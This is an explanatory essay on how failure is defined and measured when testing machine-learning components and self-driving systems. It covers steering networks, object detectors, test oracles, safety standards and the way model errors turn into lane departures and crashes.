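# Defining failure for machine-learning-enabled systems, from misclassification to lane departures and collisions

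## What counts as a failure, and of what

A machine-learning-enabled system is a machine or program in which at least one part learned its behaviour from examples instead of being explicitly programmed. Cars that steer or brake for themselves are a much-studied case. To test such a system, engineers run it, record what it does and decide whether that was acceptable. To decide, they need a definition of failure, which depends on what they are testing.

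Suppose a program labels photographs of road signs and gets 1% of them wrong. For the program alone, a failure is simply a wrong label, or misclassification, so its failure rate is 1%. Now suppose a car uses the program. If the car's camera takes 20 pictures a second and a sign stays in view for three seconds, the program labels each sign 60 times. If the errors occur at random, most signs will get at most one wrong label, and a car that acts on the majority label will almost never misread a sign. But the program may instead mislabel one snow-covered sign in all 60 pictures and label the next 99 signs correctly every time. The car then misreads one sign in a hundred for the whole approach, even though the program is still 99% accurate.

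The harm from misclassifying a road sign depends on the sign and the traffic. A car moving at 10 km/h in a queue still drives correctly if it mistakes a 30 km/h limit for 50 km/h. A car can also overshoot a stop line because it braked too late, even if it classified everything correctly.

### The parts of a driving system, and two ways to test them

The learned part is a function called a model. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier outputs a category, while other models output a number, such as a steering angle.

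Most driving systems place their models in a chain. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception uses these data to work out where the car is, where the lanes run and what is nearby. Planning predicts how other road users will move and picks a path and a speed. Control turns the path into steering and braking commands. The sign classifier belongs to perception, so its label can affect the car's motion only through planning and control.

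Some driving systems are end-to-end, meaning that one network takes in camera images and outputs driving commands, with no planner between a bad output and the car's motion. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) uses three public networks of this kind, each of which outputs only a steering angle. The training data was dashboard video in which each frame is labelled with the human driver's steering angle.

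Engineers can test either design in two ways. In model-level, or offline, testing, they feed the model recorded, labelled inputs and compare its outputs with the labels. For a steering network, the prediction error is the difference between the predicted and recorded angles. The test is open-loop because the next image is always the next frame of the recording, whatever the network outputs.

In system-level testing, or online testing, the model's outputs control a real or simulated vehicle in a closed loop. Ul Haq and colleagues describe this cycle for a simulator, which produces an image, receives a steering angle from the network, moves the car accordingly, and produces the next image from the car's new position. On a recording, a network that steers one degree too far left on every frame has the same average error as one that alternates between one degree too far left and one degree too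 far right. In the closed loop, the first network's car tends to drift towards the edge of the lane, where the network receives images that a recording of careful human driving may not contain.

Early research mostly used open-loop testing. In *Testing machine learning based systems*, Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) sorted 70 papers by what was tested. Of these, 64% tested a model in isolation, 27% tested a complete system, and 7% examined only the data. One paper looked at how several models interact. The database search dates from February 2019, so these shares describe the field's early years and are weak evidence about current research.

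The link between what is tested and what counts as a failure has held up better over time. Papers that tested a model defined failure by the type of prediction, typically as misclassification, while those that tested a vehicle defined it by how the vehicle drove. Riccio and colleagues classify two popular choices, deviation from the expected steering angle (five papers) and collisions (ten papers), as failures specific to driving. Yet by their own classification, all five steering papers tested a model alone, while eight of the ten collision papers tested a whole system. A wrong steering angle predicted for a recorded frame does not move a car, so it belongs with misclassification even though it concerns driving.

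It is hard to define an oracle, the rule that decides whether a test passed or failed, for whole-system tests. An image classifier's output can be checked against the image's label, but to test a car, somebody must first define safe driving and its limits, and driving quality usually varies by degree.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable computers had worked out a vocabulary for parts and wholes well before this. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, describe a system by the service it delivers across its boundary to a user, who may be a person or another system. From there they define three terms:

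- A **failure** is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.
- An **error** is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Somebody has to decide what the cause was, and people can disagree. A fault may lie dormant until some input activates it.

A system consists of components that are themselves systems, so the chain from fault to error to failure repeats at every level. Suppose the sign classifier's training set held very few signs under snow. That gap is a fault, which stays dormant until the first snow-covered sign activates it. The network then computes wrong internal values, which are an error, and outputs a wrong label, which is a failure of the classifier. For the car, this failure is a fault in one of its parts. The planner stores a limit of 50 where the sign shows 30,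 which is an error inside the car that doesn't yet affect how it drives. If the car then drives through the zone at 50, the car has failed too.

The chain can also stop early. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside, either because of redundancy, intentional or not, or because of how the system happens to run. For example, a digital map in the car may hold the right speed limit and override the wrong label. The system may also never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it in time when the next frame brings the right label.

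A system can also fail when every component works correctly. In an example from Riccio and colleagues, a pedestrian steps into the road, and the component that makes the final decision must choose between hitting the pedestrian and swerving out of the lane. The pedestrian detector and the lane-keeping model may both have passed all their individual tests.

The word "error" often causes confusion because machine learning uses it for a wrong output, which the dependability vocabulary calls a failure of the component. In that vocabulary, an error is the stage before a failure.

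Where the fault lies is also debatable. In the snow example, it lay in the training data. Riccio and colleagues reason that some wrong predictions are unavoidable, so a robust system should catch them, and its inability to do so is the fault. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) supports the premise, stating that learned perception "will never be perfect" and that the design of the system has to allow for it. Engineers who blame the training data would add more pictures of snowy signs, while those who blame the system would add a planner that checks labels against a map.

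If perception is never perfect, every system fails under a definition that counts any single wrong label as a system failure. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish single failures from a dependability failure, which occurs when a system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. The sign classifier fails each time it assigns a wrong label, but deciding whether one wrong label in a hundred is too many requires a stated acceptable rate.

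### Harm when nothing has broken

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, deals with electrical and electronic systems that malfunction because of a hardware fault or a development mistake. It is based on the assumption that a function is safe when it works as intended, which is doubtful for any system that must interpret its surroundings. ISO (2022) covered this gap with a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".

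ISO 21448 concerns harm from "functional insufficiencies", which come in two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the developers' requirements, such as an unusual road sign they left out. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier. Either can stay harmless until a particular circumstance on the road, called the triggering condition, activates it.

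In the standard's own example, which is close to the sign classifier, a car on a highway brakes hard because its automatic emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The system has a performance insufficiency, because its perception is not accurate enough, rather than a hardware fault such as a dead sensor or a loose wire. The triggering condition is whatever about that sign on that road led to the mistake.

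ISO distinguishes here between an element and the whole vehicle, much as the dependability vocabulary distinguishes between parts and wholes. When a triggering condition exposes a weakness in one element, the result is an "output insufficiency" of that element. The term "hazardous behaviour" applies only to the vehicle. An output insufficiency may cause hazardous behaviour on its own, or only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere in the vehicle.

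ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because the remedies differ. Avižienis and colleagues had already allowed that a service can fail because its specification described the function badly. Under ISO 21448, though, a manufacturer whose car brakes for road signs cannot defend the car's behaviour by saying that every part met its specification. The standard applies to driver assistance as well as full automation, and explicitly covers the insufficiencies of algorithms that use artificial intelligence. In October 2025, ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision.

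### The steps of a definition

A usable definition of failure starts by naming the object under test. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) links the test object, which may be a piece of software, a device or a whole vehicle, to the level of testing.

In the safety process that the National Academies describe, engineers identify the hazards and assess the risks before they write the safety requirements. For a vehicle, they can often state a requirement in ordinary words, such as "stay in the lane". A requirement for a learned component is harder to write, because nobody knows how to define formally what makes an image contain a car. In practice the labelled data serve as the specification, although they can never cover every input, so for a model alone "correct" generally means "agrees with the label".

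The third step is to choose a measure and the fourth is to set a limit on it. People often run these together. A measure is a formula that turns recorded data into a number with a unit. Schütt, Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing*, illustrate the difference with post-encroachment time, a measure for two road users whose paths cross:

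PET = t₂ − t₁

Here t₁ is the moment at which the first road user leaves the shared patch of road, and t₂ the moment at which the second enters it. A result of 3 seconds is a measurement and carries no verdict. The verdict needs a criterion, for instance that an encounter is uncritical if the time exceeds 1.5 seconds. Under that criterion 3 seconds passes. Under a limit of 4 seconds the same encounter fails. A test report that gives only the measurements has not yet said what a failure is. (A criterion can also use a graded scale, which shows how well the car did and not merely whether it passed.)

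Finally, the definition must specify when the criterion applies and how to combine the results. Steimle and colleagues use the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car to keep its distance from the one in front. A criterion about automatic slowing makes sense only while the cruise control is on, so it needs an application period with explicit conditions. Testers may apply a criterion to a single instant, a whole drive or a large set of drives. Steimle and colleagues also keep criteria out of the scenario, the description of what happens on the road, so that testers can judge one scenario by several definitions.

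For sets of drives, ISO distinguishes between an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The criterion might be one accident per given number of kilometres. The target is the result that would support a claim to have met the criterion, such as an endurance run of a fixed number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

Here is a lane-keeping test built this way, in which one of the steering networks drives a simulated car. The limit comes from Ul Haq and colleagues, but the rate in the last step is made up for illustration.

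1. **Object:** the simulated car with the network steering it.
2. **Requirement:** the car stays in its lane.
3. **Measure:** lateral position, the distance from the car's centre to the centre of the lane. The largest value in each run counts.
4. **Limit:** 1.5 metres or more is a lane departure, though whether that figure suits a given road depends on the widths of lane and car.
5. **Period and count:** every time step while the network is steering, one verdict per run, and at most one failed run in a hundred.

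Suppose a run lasts 60 seconds and the simulator logs the car's position 20 times a second, giving 1,200 values. The largest is 1.2 metres, in a sharp bend. The run passes, but the same drive would have failed with a limit of 1 metre. In a second run the car reaches 1.6 metres, but only after the tester has switched the network off, so that value falls outside the period and the run also passes. If three runs in a hundred reach the limit while the network is steering, there are three system-level failures, and the car as a whole has missed the rate in step five.

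If the first step changes, most of the others must change too. When the object under test is the network alone, no car moves, so there is no lateral position to measure. The tester has only recorded frames and the steering angles a human driver chose, and must decide how large a prediction error to tolerate.

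## Defining failure for the model on its own

What counts as a failure of the model alone depends mostly on the kind of output.

### Classifiers

A classifier fails when it gives a wrong label. Guerriero (2020), in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, takes its reliability to be the share of tests without such a failure:

R = 1 − F/T

Here T is the number of tests and F is the number that failed. In Guerriero's experiment, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits misclassified about 800 of 20,000 images, so R was 0.96.

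The formula gives every test the same weight, so R describes the test set. It describes the model in use only if each kind of input is as common in the test set as it will be in service. Software engineers call the expected mix of inputs the operational profile, which *DeepSample* (2024) describes as "a probabilistic characterization of the expected usage". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the profile into the definition itself. Their measure, λ, is the probability that the model mislabels the next input:

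λ = Σ Op(x) · I(x)

Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the model mislabels x and 0 if it does not. The sum of I(x)Op(x) over all inputs is λ, the probability that the model mislabels the next input. Reliability is then 1 − λ.

Suppose a sign classifier mislabels 1% of clear signs and 40% of snow-covered ones (the figures are made up). If one sign in a hundred has snow on it, λ is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 1.4%. For the same classifier in a region where snow covers one sign in five, λ is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 8.8%.

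Zhao and colleagues warn that test data often don't match the profile, because people tend to collect similar amounts of data for every category so that the model does well on all of them. Their method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the error rate in each cell and weights it by how often inputs fall there. On a toy problem, the average error rate over the cells was 0.30% unweighted and 0.49% weighted. The mistakes clustered near the border between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

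They also assume that successive inputs are independent, which is false for video. Sixty frames of one snow-covered sign are closer to one test than to sixty, so for a car it makes more sense to count signs than frames.

Estimating a very low failure rate requires many labelled test inputs. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) point out that testing a reliable system on a sample that only imitates expected use is inefficient, because nearly every test passes. If a model errs once in 10,000 images, a tester has to label about 100,000 to see ten failures.

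### Object detectors

A driving system must also locate objects. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Before counting failures, the tester must set two thresholds to decide which predicted box, if any, matches each labelled object.

One limit is on how much the detector's box must overlap the labelled box. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. This is a hit if the limit is 0.5, but if the limit is 0.7 it counts as two mistakes, a miss (a pedestrian without a box) and a false detection (a box without a pedestrian).

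The second limit is a confidence cut-off, below which the tester ignores a box. Lowering it turns some misses into hits but lets in more boxes around shadows and litter bins. Testers therefore report two shares:

- recall = hits / (hits + misses)
- precision = hits / (hits + false detections)

If a test set contains 100 labelled pedestrians, a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 might find 90 of them and add 5 false detections, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 95%. At a cut-off of 0.2, it might find 97 and add 60 false detections, for a recall of 97% and a precision of 62%. Which setting fails less depends on how the car responds to false detections, which the labels don't record. The number of misses is close to meaningless unless the report also gives both limits.

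### Steering networks

A steering network's output almost never equals the recorded angle exactly, so without some tolerance nearly every frame would be a failure. Write eᵢ for the prediction error on frame i. Two averages over n frames are common, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE):

MAE = (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √((e₁² + … + eₙ²) / n)

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean square error (RMSE) are both in degrees if the angles are. Because RMSE squares the errors before averaging, a few large errors raise it much more than they raise MAE. For example, over 100 frames, a network that is 1 degree off on every frame has an MAE and an RMSE of 1 degree. A network that is exactly right on 96 frames and 25 degrees off on the other four also has an MAE of 1 degree, but its RMSE is 5 degrees.

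Neither average gives the number of failures. To count them, the tester has to set a limit on the error in a single frame, and the choice of limit can reverse the ranking. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, A never fails and B fails four times. If the limit is half a degree, A fails on all 100 frames and B still fails four times.

A recorded steering angle shows only what one driver did at that moment, not how far a model's prediction can differ from it before the prediction counts as a failure. Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) observe in *DeepTest* that an image usually has no single correct steering angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations.

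Some papers avoid the problem by reporting a percentage, which is worse. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports an "accuracy" of 99.91% to 99.96% for three steering networks, computed as 1 minus the mean squared error (the square of RMSE). This figure changes with the unit of angle and is not the share of correct frames. A mean squared error of 0.0009 gives 99.91%. If the angles were in radians, the RMSE would be 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, and the same calculation in degrees would give an accuracy of about minus 195%.

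### Failure without labels

Labelling is slow, and no recording covers every kind of weather. In 2017 and 2018, three research tools used comparisons instead of labels to detect failures. The tools are now mainly of historical interest, but their two oracles, disagreement and consistency, are still standard.

DeepXplore, a tool built by Pei and colleagues, records a failure when one network's answer differs from those of other networks trained for the same task. It starts with an image on which all the networks agree, then changes it in small steps that lower one network's confidence in the shared answer while keeping the others' confidence high. The tool needs no manual labels, and on average it took less than a second to find each failure on a laptop. Starting from 2,000 images, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 differences for each of the three steering networks.

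In the paper's opening example, a network steers left for one picture and right for a slightly darker copy. The tool only compared the network's predictions for these two still images, and no car was moving, although the caption describes a car crashing into the guardrail.

Disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but not which. If all the networks make the same mistake, the tool records nothing. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Guerriero's digit experiment gives some reason for doubt. It used the majority answer of three networks as the label, and the estimated reliability was 0.985 when the true value was 0.959. Over 20,000 images, that is about 300 recorded failures instead of about 820.

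DeepTest uses consistency instead. The general method, metamorphic testing, checks a relation between outputs when nobody knows the correct output. A program that computes sines, for instance, should return opposite values for x and −x. Tian and colleagues reasoned that a steering angle should hardly change when fog or rain appears on the same road. They altered recorded frames with blur, brightness changes, small rotations and Photoshop effects for fog and rain, and recorded a failure whenever this condition did not hold:

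(recorded angle − predicted angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ · MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a factor that the tester picks, unrelated to Zhao's λ. Across three networks, the tool recorded 6,133 failures in rain and 9,018 in fog with λ at 1, 741 and 4,448 with λ at 5, and 63 and 2,801 with λ at 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 thus reduced the rain count by a factor of almost 100. The rule also tolerates larger errors from less accurate networks. On the paper's scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, a λ of 5 allows errors of 12.5 degrees from the most accurate of the three networks and nearly 18 from the least accurate.

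The researchers looked through the 6,339 failures at λ = 5 and judged 130 to be false alarms, though they conceded that such a check is subjective. One network, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog failures. It may perform poorly in fog generally, or only in fog simulated with Photoshop.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, raised exactly this objection. DeepTest's fog looked to them like a dimmed picture mixed with smoke, and its rain was a set of lines drawn on top, so nobody could tell whether a wrong angle came from a flaw in the network or in the test. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it on sunny driving footage and on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then had it redraw the sunny frames in bad weather. Their oracle ignores the human driver's angle.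 A failure is any frame for which the sunny and redrawn versions produce predictions further apart than a limit. These are their counts for three public steering networks:

| Network and weather | 10° limit | 20° limit | 30° limit | 40° limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
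| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman looks worse in rain than in snow at 10 degrees, but worse in snow at every wider limit. In rain, it is barely better than Chauffeur at 10 degrees, while at 40 degrees it has no failures and Chauffeur has 71. Autumn has 5,279 failures in rain at every limit, so the two predictions for each of those frames were more than 40 degrees apart. Steering angles in this dataset go no further than 25 degrees either way, so this looks more like a collapse in the network's output than difficulty with rain.

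An oracle that checks only consistency also passes a network that makes the same errors in all weather. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that labels everything "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless. Similarly, a steering network that always outputs zero would pass DeepRoad's test at any limit. DeepTest's rule at least includes the human driver's steering angle in the comparison.

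### What became of these tools

Later researchers kept the consistency idea but applied it differently. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) change the weather and scenery in driving images with diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. Another network then marks the road in the original and the new image, and the program automatically discards the new image if the road has changed too much. Between 52% and 99% of the generated images were valid, depending on the method, and the best method repainted only the area outside the road. They also note that DeepRoad tested networks only on separate images, whereas they put their own images inside a driving simulator.

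The relation itself has also changed. Snow is a reason to slow down, so the rule that the output should stay the same is doubtful for a network that also controls speed. *AutoMT* (2025) includes relations that expect a change, such as steering within a given range for a left turn. Missing labels remain a problem, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes the lack of an oracle as a major bottleneck.

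In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues also proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a set level, as a measure of how thorough a set of tests is. High coverage is weak evidence that a tester has found the failures. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier critical study and again found that searches guided by coverage work less well than searches that follow the network's gradients, the directions in which small changes to the input alter the output most. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that a leading successor to neuron coverage departs from the basic principles that adding tests should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not matter.

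### Images that no longer fit their label

Both oracles depend on the assumption that the altered image still shows what the original showed. Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested this assumption in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the available labels. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, though the classifier will still label it as an animal. They ran five image generators, including a version of DeepXplore they had modified to test a single classifier, and asked 220 people to label the results.

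Most of the images were recognisable, but often as something other than the original. For photographs of house numbers, only 38% of the valid images on average still showed the original digit. When one generator, Sinvad, started from fives, people recognised a digit in 90% of the results they agreed on, but a five in only 9% of those. If the new image shows a 1 and the classifier outputs 1, the tool records a failure even though the classifier is right.

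Newer generators have not removed the problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports a run in which a diffusion model produced 95 misclassified house numbers. People judged 22 of them valid, and 4 of those still showed the original digit, so 4 of the 95 recorded failures were confirmed. With the same kind of generator, people confirmed 63 of 73 failures for photographs of pizza.

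Checking a random sample of the generated images is not enough, because invalid images are more likely than valid ones to be misclassified and are therefore overrepresented among the recorded failures. In *DILLEMA* (2025), people correctly classified 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen images from its generator, but considered valid only 82.7% of the images that the classifier had got wrong. Invalid images can also inflate coverage scores, as Dola and colleagues (2021) found with three earlier tools in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*.

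Some images have no agreed label, so "misclassification" has no clear meaning for them. Riccio and Tonella showed each image to two people and discarded it if the two disagreed about its validity, which happened for 24% to 32% of the house numbers, depending on the generator. Automatic validity checks matched human judgement 78% of the time. These checks measure resemblance to the training data, so they can reject images that are odd but readable. For one generator's black-and-white house numbers, one check accepted none and the other 1%, while people accepted 61%.

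### Unequal mistakes and unequal roads

Even with perfect labels, R counts every mistake equally. Zhao and colleagues mention traffic lights, where labelling a red light green is a safety matter and the opposite mistake mostly affects performance. Two classifiers that each get 10 lights in 1,000 wrong have the same R even if one makes only the first kind of mistake and the other only the second. Counting each kind separately helps, but deciding which kinds are dangerous requires knowledge of driving. R also doesn't distinguish between missing a pedestrian 8 metres ahead and missing one 80 metres away.

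For steering, the corresponding mistake is to use one angle limit on every road. Suppose the front wheels point slightly in the wrong direction for a short time. Ignoring tyre slip, the car moves sideways by roughly

d = v² · δ · t² / (2L)

where v is the speed, δ the steering error in radians, t its duration and L the distance between the axles. With L at 2.7 metres, an error of one degree that lasts one second moves the car about 8 centimetres at 18 km/h and about 2 metres at 90 km/h. A one-degree limit is fussy in a car park and far too generous on a fast road.

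### The case for testing the model alone

There are still good reasons to define failure at the level of the model. Finding failures takes little compute, as DeepXplore's rate of one failure per second on a laptop suggests. Tests are also repeatable, since a recording supplies the same frames every time and a second version of the network can be tested on them.

The main advantage is probably that a failure is easy to trace. No planner or controller stands between the input and the output, so the tester knows which image caused the failure and can look for the reason in the data. Pei and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, trained a network on it, and generated images that this network read as 1 and a correctly trained network read as 9. They then searched the training set for the images most similar to these and found 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. Tian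 and colleagues used failures to repair models. After retraining on foggy and rainy images, one network's mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, though the test images had the same artificial effects as the new training images.

Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, argues that perception and driving decisions need different definitions of failure because only perception has a ground truth. Two people asked whether there is a car in front will give the same answer, but whether to yield at a junction is a matter of judgement, and people often make that judgement after an accident, when they already know what happened. Fewer perception mistakes make a car both safer and better, but the safest driving decision is not always the best one. A car that crept past every row of parked vehicles in case a child ran out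 would block the street. Mobileye therefore wants regulators to define reasonable risk for driving decisions, while it checks perception offline against recordings from billions of miles of driving.

Mobileye's position supports a framework for driving decisions that the company itself designed. Its claim about perception is convincing for a car straight ahead in daylight, but less so for the blurred and borderline images on which Riccio and Tonella's assessors disagreed. Mobileye also defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, so missing a car three lanes away would usually not count. To apply this definition, a tester has to work out how the car under test and everyone around it would have moved, but Mobileye wants to keep this "what would happen next" reasoning out of perception.

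## How a model error becomes a driving failure, or does not

A model's wrong output may have no effect on how the car drives, or it may cause the car to drift into the next lane.

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) treats how far an output is from the correct value separately from whether it puts the whole system in a hazardous state. An inaccurate output can be harmless. A network can also create a hazard with an accurate output, for example when it correctly locates the remnants of lane markings that road workers have removed, and the car follows them into a neighbouring lane.

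A hazard contribution mode is a way a learned component can help cause a hazard. Smith and colleagues list four, depending on whether the output is accurate and whether the developers had seen such behaviour in validation. The mode is "expected with error" if a network places the lane edge too far away because nobody allowed for sensor errors. Their example of "unexpected and accurate" is a drone that learned collision avoidance by trial and reward. Banking left usually earns the highest reward, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right when they meet head-on. Developers can mostly prevent the expected modes with better data and requirements, while the unexpected ones require detection and recovery during operation.

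Smith and colleagues present the scheme conceptually, without an experiment. It assumes that a safety limit for the component has been derived from a limit for the whole vehicle, but they do not say how to derive it. For steering, the derivation is easy to get wrong, even though it looks like simple geometry.

### Small steering errors that add up

Ul Haq and colleagues needed a limit on steering error for their comparison of offline and online testing. They calculated that an error of about 2.5 degrees would take a car one metre from the centre of its lane, assuming a speed of 30 km/h and a time of 2.7 seconds. The time is a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react and brake.

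That figure fits a car that points in a slightly wrong direction and drives straight on. At 30 km/h the car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, so a heading error of 2.5 degrees moves it sideways by

22.5 m × sin 2.5° ≈ 0.98 m

But the networks output a steering angle, not a heading. If the front wheels point 2.5 degrees too far to one side, the car follows a curve and its heading error keeps growing. The earlier formula for sideways drift, d = v²δt²/(2L), with 2.7 metres between the axles, gives

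d = (8.33² × 0.0436 × 2.7²) / (2 × 2.7) ≈ 4.1 m

By then the car points about 21 degrees away from the road. An error of 0.6 degrees is enough to make the car drift one metre. This second calculation does not come from Ul Haq and colleagues, and it assumes that nothing steers the car back.

The calculation also assumes that the labels give the angle of the front wheels, which is uncertain. Ul Haq and colleagues followed DeepTest in reading a label of 1 as 25 degrees, and they found no statement of the unit elsewhere. If the labels instead give the angle of the steering wheel, and turning it 15 degrees turns the front wheels by one degree, an error of 2.5 degrees causes a drift of only 27 centimetres. For a one-metre departure, the 2.5-degree limit is therefore about four times too loose if the labels describe the front wheels, and nearly four times too strict if they describe the steering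 wheel.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Here is the same car at 30 km/h, with front-wheel errors of 2.5 degrees on each of 20 frames a second:

| Steering error over 2.7 seconds | Mean absolute error | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|
| Left on every frame | 2.5° | 4.1 m |
| Left or right at random | 2.5° | typically 0.6 m |
| Left and right in turn | 2.5° | less than 0.1 m |

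The root mean square error is 2.5 degrees in all three cases too.

In a closed loop, the network can also correct its own errors. Suppose a network steers 0.6 degrees too far left on a straight road, but steers back towards the centre by one degree for every metre of offset. The car drifts left until the correction cancels the bias, and settles 0.6 metres from the centre. With the same bias but a correction of only 0.3 degrees per metre, the car settles 2 metres from the centre, past the 1.5-metre limit for a lane departure. A recording of a careful driver contains few large offsets, so an offline test on it is a poor measure of how strongly the network corrects them.

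Ul Haq and colleagues show a run in which the network's prediction error was below one degree on every image in the offline test, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre when the network steered. They explain that small errors accumulated. This is plausible, because at 30 km/h a constant front-wheel error of one degree would move a car that far in about 2.6 seconds. However, they measured the small errors on images from a car that the network was not steering. Once the network was steering, the car's drift changed the images, and the errors on those new images may have been larger.

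### Views that the training data lacks

There is good evidence from aircraft that errors grow as a vehicle leaves its usual path. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. The network takes a camera image and estimates the aeroplane's distance from the line and its heading, and a controller steers accordingly. They divided the taxiway into five zones and checked the network's position estimates on 11,108 labelled images:

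| True position | Images | Correct zone | Estimated to be on the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the network's good result in the centre to training data that mostly showed an aeroplane following the line. The network almost never confused left with right (8 images out of 11,108). The mistake in the last column is more dangerous, because if the aeroplane is far left and the estimate puts it on the centre line, the controller does not steer it back. An early error that moves the aeroplane off the line therefore makes the next error more likely.

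The network's overall accuracy for position was 62%, a figure that depends on the mix of positions in the test set.

### Errors that last for several frames

A detector's mistakes don't add up in the way steering errors do, but they can persist. Most driving software includes a tracker, which links detections of the same object from one frame to the next and can bridge short gaps. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the tracker deletes a pedestrian after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that five given frames are all misses is

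0.1⁵ = 0.00001

But misses tend to come in runs, as with the snow-covered sign. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the result is

0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066

For a detector with 90% recall, which misses 10% of frames, five consecutive misses are more than 6,000 times as likely when misses persist as when they are independent. This assumes that a hit is followed by a miss one time in 90, and a miss by another miss nine times in ten. Over a three-second approach at 20 frames a second, independent misses would produce a gap of five or more frames about once in 2,000 approaches, while persistent misses would produce about 43 such gaps in 100 approaches.

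Giving the tracker a longer memory helps much less when misses are persistent than when they are independent. Doubling the limit from five frames to ten reduces the probability to one in ten billion with independent misses, but only from 0.066 to 0.039 with persistent ones. A longer memory also makes the tracker keep tracking false detections and people who have already left the road.

### Searching for the errors that matter

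One way to find the harmful errors is to work out first where an error could change the outcome. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, did this for automatic emergency braking. Falsification is a search for an input that makes a system break a formally stated requirement, in this case that the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero. It is compositional here because they analyse the classifier and the rest of the car separately:

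1. Simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and note the starting speeds and distances at which it crashes anyway.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting points that are safe in step 1 but lead to a crash in step 2. They call these the region of uncertainty, since only there can the classifier decide the outcome.
4. Generate images that match this region and find some that the real classifier gets wrong.
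5. Simulate the car with those images and see whether it crashes.

In the first case study by Dreossi and colleagues, a car used a camera and an image classifier to detect obstacles more than 30 metres away, and radar to detect closer ones. The obstacle was a stationary car. When the classifier missed it, the moving car crashed if it started 40 metres away at 25 mph (40 km/h), but stopped with 7.7 metres to spare if it started 45 metres away at the same speed. It crashed again from 45 metres at 27 mph. The researchers then moved the obstacle sideways in the picture so that the classifier recognised it, and kept the speed and distance the same. The car stopped 9.1 metres short of the obstacle, so the wrong label had caused the crash.

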